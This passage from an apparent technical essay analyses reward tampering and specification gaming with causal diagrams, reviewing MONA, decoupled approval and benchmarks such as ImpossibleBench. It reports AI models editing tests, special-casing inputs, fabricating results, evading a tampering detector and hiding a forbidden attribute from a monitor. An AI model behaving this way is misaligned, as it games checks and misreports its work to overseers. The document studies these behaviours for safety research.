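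But the recommender would then have a control incentive on whatever the penalty protects, like the coding agent penalised for changing its scorer. If it lost reward whenever a user's opinions differed from last month's, it would gain by withholding news that might change the user's mind for good reasons. The designer would also have to decide which changes are bad and how heavily to penalise each, and opinions are delicate because this is hard to decide. A path-specific objective instead tries to make the agent indifferent to the user's opinions.

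Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate indifference with an agent whose goal is to get ice cream. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent trained on rewards computed as if the person were still standing there takes the long route.

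Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. When this left the person in the river, the agent took the short route. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a score that deducts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the standard agent. They think this flexibility is often desirable. It would be less desirable if the agent could have helped the person out of the water, because the objective doesn't reward that either.

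### Estimating what the variable would have been

A path-specific objective needs the value of Z under the default. If the designer can simulate the whole system, the best option is to simulate a trusted policy and record how Z changes. Otherwise, the designer can use a rule for how Z normally changes or freeze Z at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns. Everitt and colleagues' current-RF optimisation corresponds to freezing the reward function's settings, and the counterfactual reward function corresponds to simulating a trusted policy.

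Experiments cannot in general measure path-specific effects over more than one time step. Suppose a good post makes a user return more often, which the designer allows, and frequent visits then change the user's opinions, an effect the designer wants to exclude from the objective. The objective then depends on what someone would click if they had returned often but had the opinions of someone who had not. No experiment can create this combination, so the designer has to assume enough about the underlying functions to calculate the answer, as in a simulator. A poor estimate still removes the control incentive, provided it does not depend on the action, but the agent then optimises a somewhat wrong quantity.

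Farquhar and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the default in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users clicked according to their preferences, became more loyal when they clicked, and grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten training steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. On average over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time.

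Removing the incentive reduced the drift but did not stop it, because the simulated preferences were unstable by construction. Even random recommendations changed preferences to some extent, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same topics.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind ran the first experiments on removing tampering incentives from agents with neural networks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, they trained agents on *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore maximise approval one action at a time. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the feedback it requests on the other.

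Suppose working deserves approval 1 and pressing a button deserves −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it carries out receives 9 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. When a decoupled agent presses the button, it receives 9 if it asked about pressing and 11 if it asked about working. When it doesn't press the button, it receives −1 and 1 for the same questions. Working scores 2 more in both cases, so the agent learns to work.

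The proof covers this kind of corruption, which adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action can raise the score specifically for questions about that action. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor to approve of persuasion.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional environment in which agents collect apples. The environment stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table gives averages over two training runs.

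| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

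The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so 6 percent is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent matched that rate. The detector worked well on an agent that was not trained against it, but an agent that was learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval agents moved the blocks when they found them on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. The approval signal came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested an excellent supervisor. It did not test whether people could judge actions that well, especially actions the agent never takes.

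### One step at a time

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a later method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses short-sightedness as its main defence. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually follows.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn reward through every later state. With MONA, the only utility nodes for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. Farquhar and colleagues apply the diagram test and conclude that the MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. This conclusion is sound because the diagram has no path from the action through later states or rewards to its utility nodes. They also state in their theorem that the ordinary agent has such incentives, but the paths in its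 diagram show only that these incentives are possible. MONA still leaves an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards for both.

In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It got a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to be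 a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The second setting was a loan decision. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always determined the right answer, while cash flow matched the right answer 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model's summaries almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and it scored about as well as possible without the nationality.

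The third was a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that plans far ahead blocks the camera with one box and then earns the reward for both. A MONA agent did not learn this hack, which became more likely as the researchers lengthened the planning horizon.

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried approving each summary according to how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with it, and the model went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone. In the diagram, this kind of approval adds an arrow from a later state to the approval node, which restores the path that MONA had removed. A milder version of the problem arises if the overseer consults a prediction market. Traders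 might notice the hidden nationality and predict a good result, raising the approval without the overseer knowing why.

MONA does not affect cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that in their programming setting the model could still hard-code the expected answers on its second turn. The invented coding agent makes a single decision, so MONA would not change its incentives to special-case the tests and rewrite the scorer. The designer has to choose steps small enough to judge.

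Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent an agent from stumbling on a multi-step scheme. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that short-sighted training excludes any particular class of hacks, because the first step of a scheme may happen to look good on its own. They also expect agents trained this way to perform worse. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and described it as preparation for much more capable ones.

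Farquhar and colleagues left open how much outcome information an approval signal can contain before MONA's protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to map the range between pure foresight and ordinary reinforcement learning. It reproduces the difference between MONA and ordinary training in the gridworld and adds several ways of learning the approval signal. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for this mapping in a realistic setting, but the two-box gridworld is far from realistic.

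## Specification gaming as a control incentive on a proxy

None of these redesigns would stop the coding agent from special-casing the tests, which takes one step and leaves the scorer intact. The weakness is that the reward depends on P (the tests pass), while the designer wants T (the program works). P is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that earns reward in place of the intended outcome. The simplest definition of gaming in terms of control incentives is that an agent games when it has a control incentive on the proxy.

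### The incentive every agent has

The honest coding agent is a counterexample to this proposal. When it can only idle or work, it has a control incentive on P as well as on T, because it earns its reward by passing the tests.

Nearly any agent that earns its reward through a proxy P has a control incentive on P. As long as the scorer is intact, the reward R equals P, so giving P the value it would have had under another decision d yields the reward that d would have earned. P therefore has a control incentive whenever some available decision would earn a different expected reward from the optimal one. The only agents without this incentive are those whose choices make no difference to their expected reward, and nobody could train such agents to do anything.

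Designers who use these diagrams deliberately keep the control incentive on the proxy. Everitt and colleagues redesigned a post recommender so that it has no incentive to control the user's opinions but keeps one to control the predicted clicks, which is why it would still deliver content that users like.

Suppose the coding agent can special-case the tests but cannot rewrite the scorer. Special-casing earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.8 on average, so special-casing is the only optimal policy. If the agent had idled, P would have been 0, and setting P to 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so P has a control incentive. If the agent had worked honestly, T would have been 1 with probability 0.8. Changing T in this way leaves the reward at 1, because the special-cased tests pass whether or not the program works, so T has no control incentive.

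The table adds the honest agent and the agent that can rewrite its scorer, whose incentives follow from the same kind of calculation.

| Available actions | Optimal action | Expected R | Incentive on T (program works)? | Incentive on P (tests pass)? | Incentive on S (scorer rewritten)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, work | Work | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idle, work, special-case | Special-case the tests | 1 | No | Yes | No |
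| Idle, work, special-case, rewrite | Rewrite the scorer | 2 | No | No | Yes |

All three agents fit the same diagram, which admits all three incentives, so the path test cannot distinguish between honest work, gaming and tampering. Distinguishing them requires the functions and the list of available actions.

### An incentive on the proxy but not on the outcome

In the table, only the special-casing agent has an incentive on P but none on T. This suggests repairing the definition so that an agent games if it has a control incentive on the proxy but none on the intended outcome.

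*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the closest published definition, which concerns people adapting to a classifier. In its example, a company filters job applicants with a classifier, and applicants respond by contributing more to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the applicants improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the applicants' scores without improving their skill. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true quality, while improvement changes both. The paper measures the average true quality after people have responded to the classifier, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

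Miller and colleagues show that we can't tell whether a classifier encourages gaming just by checking in the causal graph whether its features cause the outcome. In their example, a feature X raises true quality Y, which in turn raises a feature Z, and the classifier uses only Z. We can think of X as study, Y as skill and Z as a test score. Raising the score directly does nothing for skill. But applicants choose whatever is easiest, and it may be easier to study and raise the score together than to raise the score without studying.

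Two sets of costs that fit their formula give opposite results. Let a be the change in study and b the change in the score, and let the applicant's payoff be b minus the cost.

- If the cost is a²/2 + b²/2, the best response is a = 0 and b = 1. Skill doesn't change, so the classifier encourages gaming.
- If the cost is a² − ab + b²/2, the best response is a = 1 and b = 2. Skill rises by 1, so the same classifier encourages improvement.

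The graph is the same in both cases, which matches the result for the coding agents. Miller and colleagues also prove that any successful procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. According to *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023), earlier work avoided this problem by assuming either that nothing people could manipulate caused the outcome (in research on gaming) or that people could act only through real effort (in research on improvement).

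The measure used by Miller and colleagues differs from the repaired definition when an agent does the task but also games the proxy as a precaution. Suppose the coding agent can work honestly and then special-case any test that still fails. This earns a reward of 1, the same as pure special-casing, and the program works with probability 0.8. T has no control incentive because the reward is 1 whatever T is, so the repaired definition counts the agent as gaming. By the other measure, the agent improves the outcome, because the program would never have worked if the agent had idled. However, the designer cannot use the tests to tell whether the program works.

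### Agents that could have gamed

Ties between optimal policies cause another problem for the repaired definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a recommender that earns a reward of 1 if a user watches what it shows. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. The user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive, so matching the preference and showing addictive content are both optimal.

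We can add a variable for the intended outcome, that the content suits the user. For a recommender that shows addictive content, this variable does not affect the reward, so there is no control incentive on it. The control incentive on watching remains. The repaired definition therefore classifies the recommender as gaming even if training has produced the helpful policy.

The same paper defines intention for the policy an agent actually follows. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. The helpful recommender intends to suit the user, because it would do just as well by showing a badly matched show if that show were guaranteed to suit the user. The addictive recommender does not intend to suit the user. Defining gaming by intention instead of incentive, so that an agent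 games if it intends the proxy and not the outcome, gives the right answer for both recommenders and all three coding agents, but does not help with an agent that is partly honest.

### Partly honest agents

Suppose a program needs two features, and the reward is the number of features whose tests pass. The tests for the login page are hidden, so only honest work can pass them, and in this example it always does. The tests for the search box are visible, and honest work passes them half the time. An agent that builds the login page and special-cases the search tests earns 2, while an agent that works honestly on both earns 1.5 on average.

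Let T be the number of features that work and P the number whose tests pass. The partly honest agent has T = 1 and P = 2. If T were 0, as it would be if the agent had idled, P and the reward would both be 1. T and P therefore both have control incentives. The fully honest agent has the same pattern of incentives, so the repaired definition fails to detect the cheating on the search box.

Giving each feature its own pair of variables solves this case, since the agent then has an incentive on the search tests and none on the search box. But the same problem can occur within one feature, because an agent can handle ordinary searches properly and special-case the awkward ones. The analyst therefore has to divide the outcome finely enough to separate the cases where the agent cheats from those where it doesn't.

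*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot that moves around 25 cells, four of them dirty, and should carry the dirt to a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt under a rug scores as well as removing it. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing. A policy that carried dirt to the bin instead averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. An agent trained only on the sensor score in a single layout covered two pieces and delivered none.

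Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand, and added examples of honest cleaning to its training. Dirt disappears from the sensor's view only when the robot delivers it, covers it or holds it, so the gain in sensor score exactly equals deliveries plus penalised events. The retrained agent gained 3 on the sensor, delivered two pieces and was still holding a third when time ran out. Under Osei's accounting, the third piece counts as gaming, though it could as easily be clumsiness, and the evaluation covers only one run in one layout. The accounting works because the designer could list every way to fool the sensor. No one could make such a list for a coding agent, which has too many ways to pass a test.

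Even when the robot cleans as intended, the incentive definition fits its behavior poorly. The sensor registers a cell as clean when the robot picks up the dirt, so a delivery raises the score only by freeing the robot to pick up more. The last delivery of an episode adds nothing to the score, so the sensor gives the robot no incentive to make it, even though the designer wants it made.

### Effects that bypass the outcome

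Another repair is to look for any effect on the proxy P that does not go through the outcome T. The test holds T at the value it would have had if the agent had idled, and checks whether P under the agent's chosen action still differs from P under idling. Causal analysts call this difference a natural direct effect.

When an agent works honestly, P follows T, so holding T at 0 makes P 0 and there is no direct effect. When it special-cases, P is 1 even with T held at 0. The search tests give the partly honest agent a direct effect of 1, so this version detects it. It also detects the agent that special-cases only after honest work has failed.

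*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) in effect turns this test into an experiment. It uses programming tasks from existing benchmarks, with tests altered to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3, and instructs agents to put the specification first. A correct program then fails, which blocks the honest path from T to P, so any agent that passes must have used another path. Researchers therefore don't have to decide whether an individual program was written in good faith.

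SWE-bench tasks involve repairing real software across several files. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tests on versions of these tasks with one expected value altered so that honest work could not pass. It passed 2.9 percent on short problems from LiveCodeBench. These figures for 2025 models measure how often a model cheats when honest work cannot succeed, not how many of its passes on ordinary tasks are honest.

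Some models cheated by editing the tests, although their instructions forbade it, which is tampering with the scorer. Others gamed the tests by special-casing the test inputs, or by making a function count its own calls and return a different answer the second time. A third kind of cheating falls between gaming and tampering. The program returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so the test file is unchanged but its comparisons no longer check the answer.

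Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the special-casing. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the agent's decision to the scorer but leaves the direct arrow to the test results. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, because an agent can hardly special-case inputs it has never seen. It also lowered the models' performance on the ordinary tasks, presumably because visible tests help with honest programming too. If the only path from the decision to P runs through T, no causal model that fits the diagram contains a direct effect of the decision on P. This is the only firm conclusion about gaming that the arrows alone can support.

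This definition counts many legitimate direct effects as gaming. Suppose a reviewer awards 1 point if the program works and 0.5 if the code is readable. With T held at 0, an agent that writes readable code still gets 0.5, so readable code counts as gaming. The designer can add readability to T but, as with the graders who preferred tabs or spaces, would have to do the same for everything else that a reviewer reasonably likes. The graph does not help the designer judge what is reasonable. Miller and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" often express a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system.

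### Outcomes that nobody can write down

Both repairs assume that the intended outcome can be a node in the diagram. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) considers users who give an agent written instructions that only partly express their intention. The instructions leave out some requirements, constraints the users took for granted, and alternatives they rejected without recording why. An agent that follows the instructions to the letter can violate the intention on any of these points.

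For example, a user might ask an agent to make a web page load in under a second, and the agent might do so by deleting the photographs. Load time can be a node, but the definition also needs a node for what the user wanted. No one could have written that node's function beforehand, because the user had not thought about the photographs. After the fact, it is easy to add a node for the photographs and show that the agent's effect on load time bypassed it. The definition then works only for cases that people have already recognised as gaming.

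A defender could define T as whatever the user would endorse after a full inspection, arguing that a node needs to be well defined but not measurable. This is coherent, but it makes T a judgment of everything the agent did. The diagram then no longer separates the outcome from the ways the agent could reach it, which leaves only a comparison between two ways of scoring the agent's behaviour.

### Comparing two reward functions

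Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from exactly that comparison and use no causal graph. They take two reward functions and a set Π of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy under each. The two functions are *hackable* relative to Π if there are policies π and π′ in it such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

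Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase expected return under one function while decreasing it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable.

For the coding agent, let J₁ be the expected proxy reward and J₂ the chance that the program works. If the agent can only idle or work, J₁ and J₂ are both higher for working, so they are unhackable. Adding special-casing makes them hackable, because it scores 1 on J₁ and 0 on J₂, while honest work scores 0.8 on both. The same definition covers the partly honest agent, since cheating on the search box raises its proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the average number of working features from 1.5 to 1. Readable code causes no trouble either, because J₂ already includes readability if the designer values it, so nobody needs to ask which path the agent's influence took.

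Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward function are unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

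That exception depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again rewards the attic and the bedroom. Always cleaning the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. The functions are now hackable, because the first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

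The main theorem generalises this. Call a reward function *trivial* if it values all the policies in the set equally. If the set is large enough to contain some policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities, then two non-trivial functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove it most simply for policies that may remember the past, so that an agent can toss a coin once at the start and then stick to one plan:

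1. Suppose the two functions are unhackable and neither is trivial. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Mix them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily.
2. Take any other policy π. Under the first function it is worth the same as the mixture with some λ = α, and under the second the same as the mixture with some λ = β.
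3. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would be better than π under one function and worse under the other, which would make the functions hackable. So α equals β.
4. Every policy therefore has the same position on the scale under both functions, and the two rankings agree.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set is large enough. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* and the abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper both summarise the theorem as requiring one of the functions to be constant, but it also allows two functions that rank every policy alike.

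Unhackability is less restrictive for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof. With exactly two policies, a non-trivial partner must rank one above the other, so its ranking either agrees with the original function's or contradicts it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

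As a definition of gaming, hackability has much the same defect as a control incentive on the proxy, since almost every imperfect proxy is hackable once the agent can choose freely among policies. Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions and a set of policies, not of what any agent did. Suppose special-casing is impossible and an agent can write a good program under the right name, a good program under a name the tests don't accept, or a program that works half the time under the right name. The half-working program scores higher on the tests than the misnamed one, but the designer prefers the misnamed one, so the proxy is hackable. Yet the policy that scores highest on the proxy is to write the good program under the right name, which is not gaming.

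Skalse and colleagues note as a limitation that their definition is symmetric between the proxy and the true reward, although behaviour that does well by the true reward and badly by the proxy is usually harmless, since training is unlikely to find it. They suggest allowing small disagreements, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to meet it, and leave both to future work. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, citing experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and saw hacking in five.

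Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward relative to a reference policy, which makes the proxy reasonable to optimise. Hacking occurs if the best policy by the proxy does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. If the reference is honest work, the special-casing coding agent is hacking, because its program works with probability 0 instead of 0.8, while the agent that writes the ordinary honest program is not. If the reference were idling, the special-casing agent would do no worse than the reference and would not count as hacking. Someone has to choose the reference, and the sensible choice is a policy already known to be acceptable, as with the baselines for tampering.

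Neither definition separates gaming from tampering. Rewriting the scorer earns 2 and produces no working program, so it reverses the ranking just as special-casing does. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering whose effects show in the state of the world. Unpunished tampering would then be another flaw in the reward. This argument assumes that tampering leaves the reward function intact. The control incentives in the table separate gaming from tampering, since one agent gains through the tests and the other through the scorer.

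### Raters as part of the measurement

The proxy is often a person's approval. The agent writes a summary or shows a post, and a human rater's response is the reward. Raters have to see what they are rating, so the agent's behaviour can influence their mood and preferences before they judge it. Even if the agent acts only once, the diagram has a directed path from its behaviour through the rater's preferences to the feedback, and so admits a control incentive on those preferences.

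Researchers have proposed *scalable oversight*, in which a helper AI examines the agent's work and advises the rater, for instance by pointing out an error in a convincing summary. The helper adds a second path, from the behaviour through the advice to the feedback, but leaves the existing paths in place. The agent therefore still has a control incentive on the rater's preferences, and it may also gain by influencing the advice.

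Suppose an agent can write a plain summary or a stirring one. Calm raters approve with probability 0.7 and stirred raters with probability 0.9, so the stirring summary is better for the agent. If a helper warns the rater about half of the stirring summaries, and a warned rater approves with probability 0.3, approval of the stirring summary falls to 0.6 and the agent does best with the plain one. The rater's mood still has a control incentive, because stirring the rater during the plain summary would raise approval from 0.7 to 0.9. The warnings have one too, because warning the rater half the time would lower approval of the plain summary to 0.5. The helper has stopped the manipulation without removing either incentive. It would fail if it did not notice a style of manipulation, or if it had its own reasons to cooperate with the agent. A diagram with one decision cannot represent those reasons.

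Another proposal is to give feedback on a model's internal computations, so that a rater could detect plans to deceive. Training changes the internals in response to feedback, while the way behaviour follows from them stays fixed, so the internals are a better choice for the decision node than the behaviour. If only the behaviour were the decision, the agent would seem to have no control over what the rater sees inside. With the internals as the decision, one path runs from them through the behaviour to the rater's preferences, as before. A second path runs through the interpretation that the rater receives, so the diagram admits an incentive for internals that look harmless to the tool that reads them.

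An agent that exploits these paths is tampering if the rater is part of the process that computes the reward, and gaming if not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes the feedback that trains a reward model among the things to protect from tampering, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls influencing the users who train such a model *feedback tampering*. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". They count this as tampering that already happens if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content.

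Under these definitions, an agent is tampering if it changes what a rater likes. It is gaming if it leaves the rater's standards unchanged and writes a fluent summary that omits the key points. A helper can correct the judgement of a fooled rater by listing the missing points, but a rater whose preferences have shifted may still approve the summary.

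## Do trained models act on the incentives a diagram assigns them?

Control and response incentives describe optimal policies, and we assumed the invented coding agent was optimal. A trained model may be too weak to find the best policy, or it may be very capable but pursue something other than the reward in the diagram. In either case, we cannot predict what it will do from the definitions alone. The control test can still rule out gains through a variable, because that half of its proof does not assume an optimal policy.

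We can see how much the optimality assumption matters by putting different models in the same environment. The diagram, its functions and its optimal policies are then the same for every model, so the definitions assign them all the same incentives.

### One environment, many models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek the same set of tasks, such as searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Each model worked through a command line for up to 15 minutes. A grader outside the model's reach recomputed the answers, and a separate set of rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for exploits, including reading answers left near the task, editing scoring code and fabricating intermediate results. The instructions did not mention cheating or evaluation. An honest solution was always available,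 unlike in the earlier ImpossibleBench, which measured what models do when they can only pass by cheating.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a measured rate of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between the extremes is too large to be chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 percent. After the initial training, DeepSeek refined V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman notes that the two models differ in everything that followed the initial training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

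Each task also had a hard variant, with more data, tighter limits and decoys, but the same opportunities to cheat. The table gives the exploit rates for some of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
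| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. By contrast, an agent that only maximised its score would cheat every time, on easy and hard tasks alike, because special-casing would earn 1 whether the coding agent's honest work succeeded with probability 0.8 or 0.4.

We could keep the assumption that models are optimal by giving each one an aversion to cheating, worth c units of reward. Special-casing would then be worth 1 − c, so a model would cheat on the easier task if c were below 0.2 and on the harder one if c were below 0.6. This fits the pattern in the table, but c is a property of the model, and a diagram of the environment doesn't include it. The analyst would first have to measure how often the model cheats, which the diagram was supposed to help predict.

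It can also be unclear which score belongs in the utility node. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. The submission passed the script, but recomputation on hidden data exposed the exploit. Inventing figures was the easiest way to earn utility if utility is the script's result, but it gained nothing if utility is the hidden grader's result. R1-Zero acted as if the script's result counted. Neither result was a reward in the sense of a training signal, since the test did not update R1-Zero.

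A broader set of tasks gives similar results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Two of the settings come close to measuring a response incentive directly, because the researchers intervene on a variable and check whether the decision changes, as the definition of a response requires. In one, a customer service model has to give each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers vary whether the customer is friendly or belligerent and measure how much more often the model leaves out the link for the belligerent one. A model that maximised its ratings would withhold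 the link from customers who were likely to rate it badly, so the customer's mood has a response incentive under that objective. In the other setting, an email assistant decides whether its user should read a message recommending a different email assistant, and the researchers compare this with its decision about a message recommending a different Slack assistant.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent program. The cheating was frequent enough to disturb METR's measurements. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, and under that rule the model succeeded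 half the time on tasks that take people about 11.3 hours. METR says this result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account METR published.

An earlier METR exercise, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered public models and models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, reports that 16 percent of the exercise's successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. We cannot compare this figure directly with Thaman's rates, which count all runs.

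### Closing a path and giving an instruction

Thaman then hardened the environment by randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the scoring files and their formats, and restricting which files the model could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a relative fall of 87.7 percent, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after). The starting figure is odd, because the rates listed for the 13 models average about 4.6 percent, but the fall from that lower figure would still be more than 80 percent.

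Some of this hardening corresponds to deleting arrows in a diagram. In one run on the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It noticed a directory that the instructions had not mentioned, found the answers there and copied them out in two steps instead of about eight. Once Thaman removed the directory, o3 solved the task honestly. In the diagram, this change removes the information link from the stored answers to the decision, whereas protecting the scoring files removes an arrow from the decision to the scorer.

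A designer who deletes an arrow does not need to know how strongly the model tends to cheat. No model can copy an answer that never reaches it or raise its score through a file it cannot change. This is the use of the diagrams that the theorems support.

The other measures leave the arrows in place. Verifying each step changes only the functions, so that an invented result fails. Protecting the scoring alone cut the exploit rate by 41.5 percent and restricting files alone cut it by 36.9 percent, both much less than all four measures together. Closing a path also doesn't stop a model from trying it. Thaman counts attempts to crash the grader as exploits although they never earn credit, so even a perfectly sealed environment could have an exploit rate above zero.

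A diagram can rule out an incentive only if the paths it leaves out are really absent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that use a command line. Researchers told three leading models to look for exploits without showing them the checking code, and confirmed an exploit in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had one. Because the researchers asked for exploits, these figures are evidence of how many paths are open and how many a model can find, but only weak evidence of how often a model would use one unprompted. They suggest that the designers of many benchmarks would have left open paths out of their diagrams.

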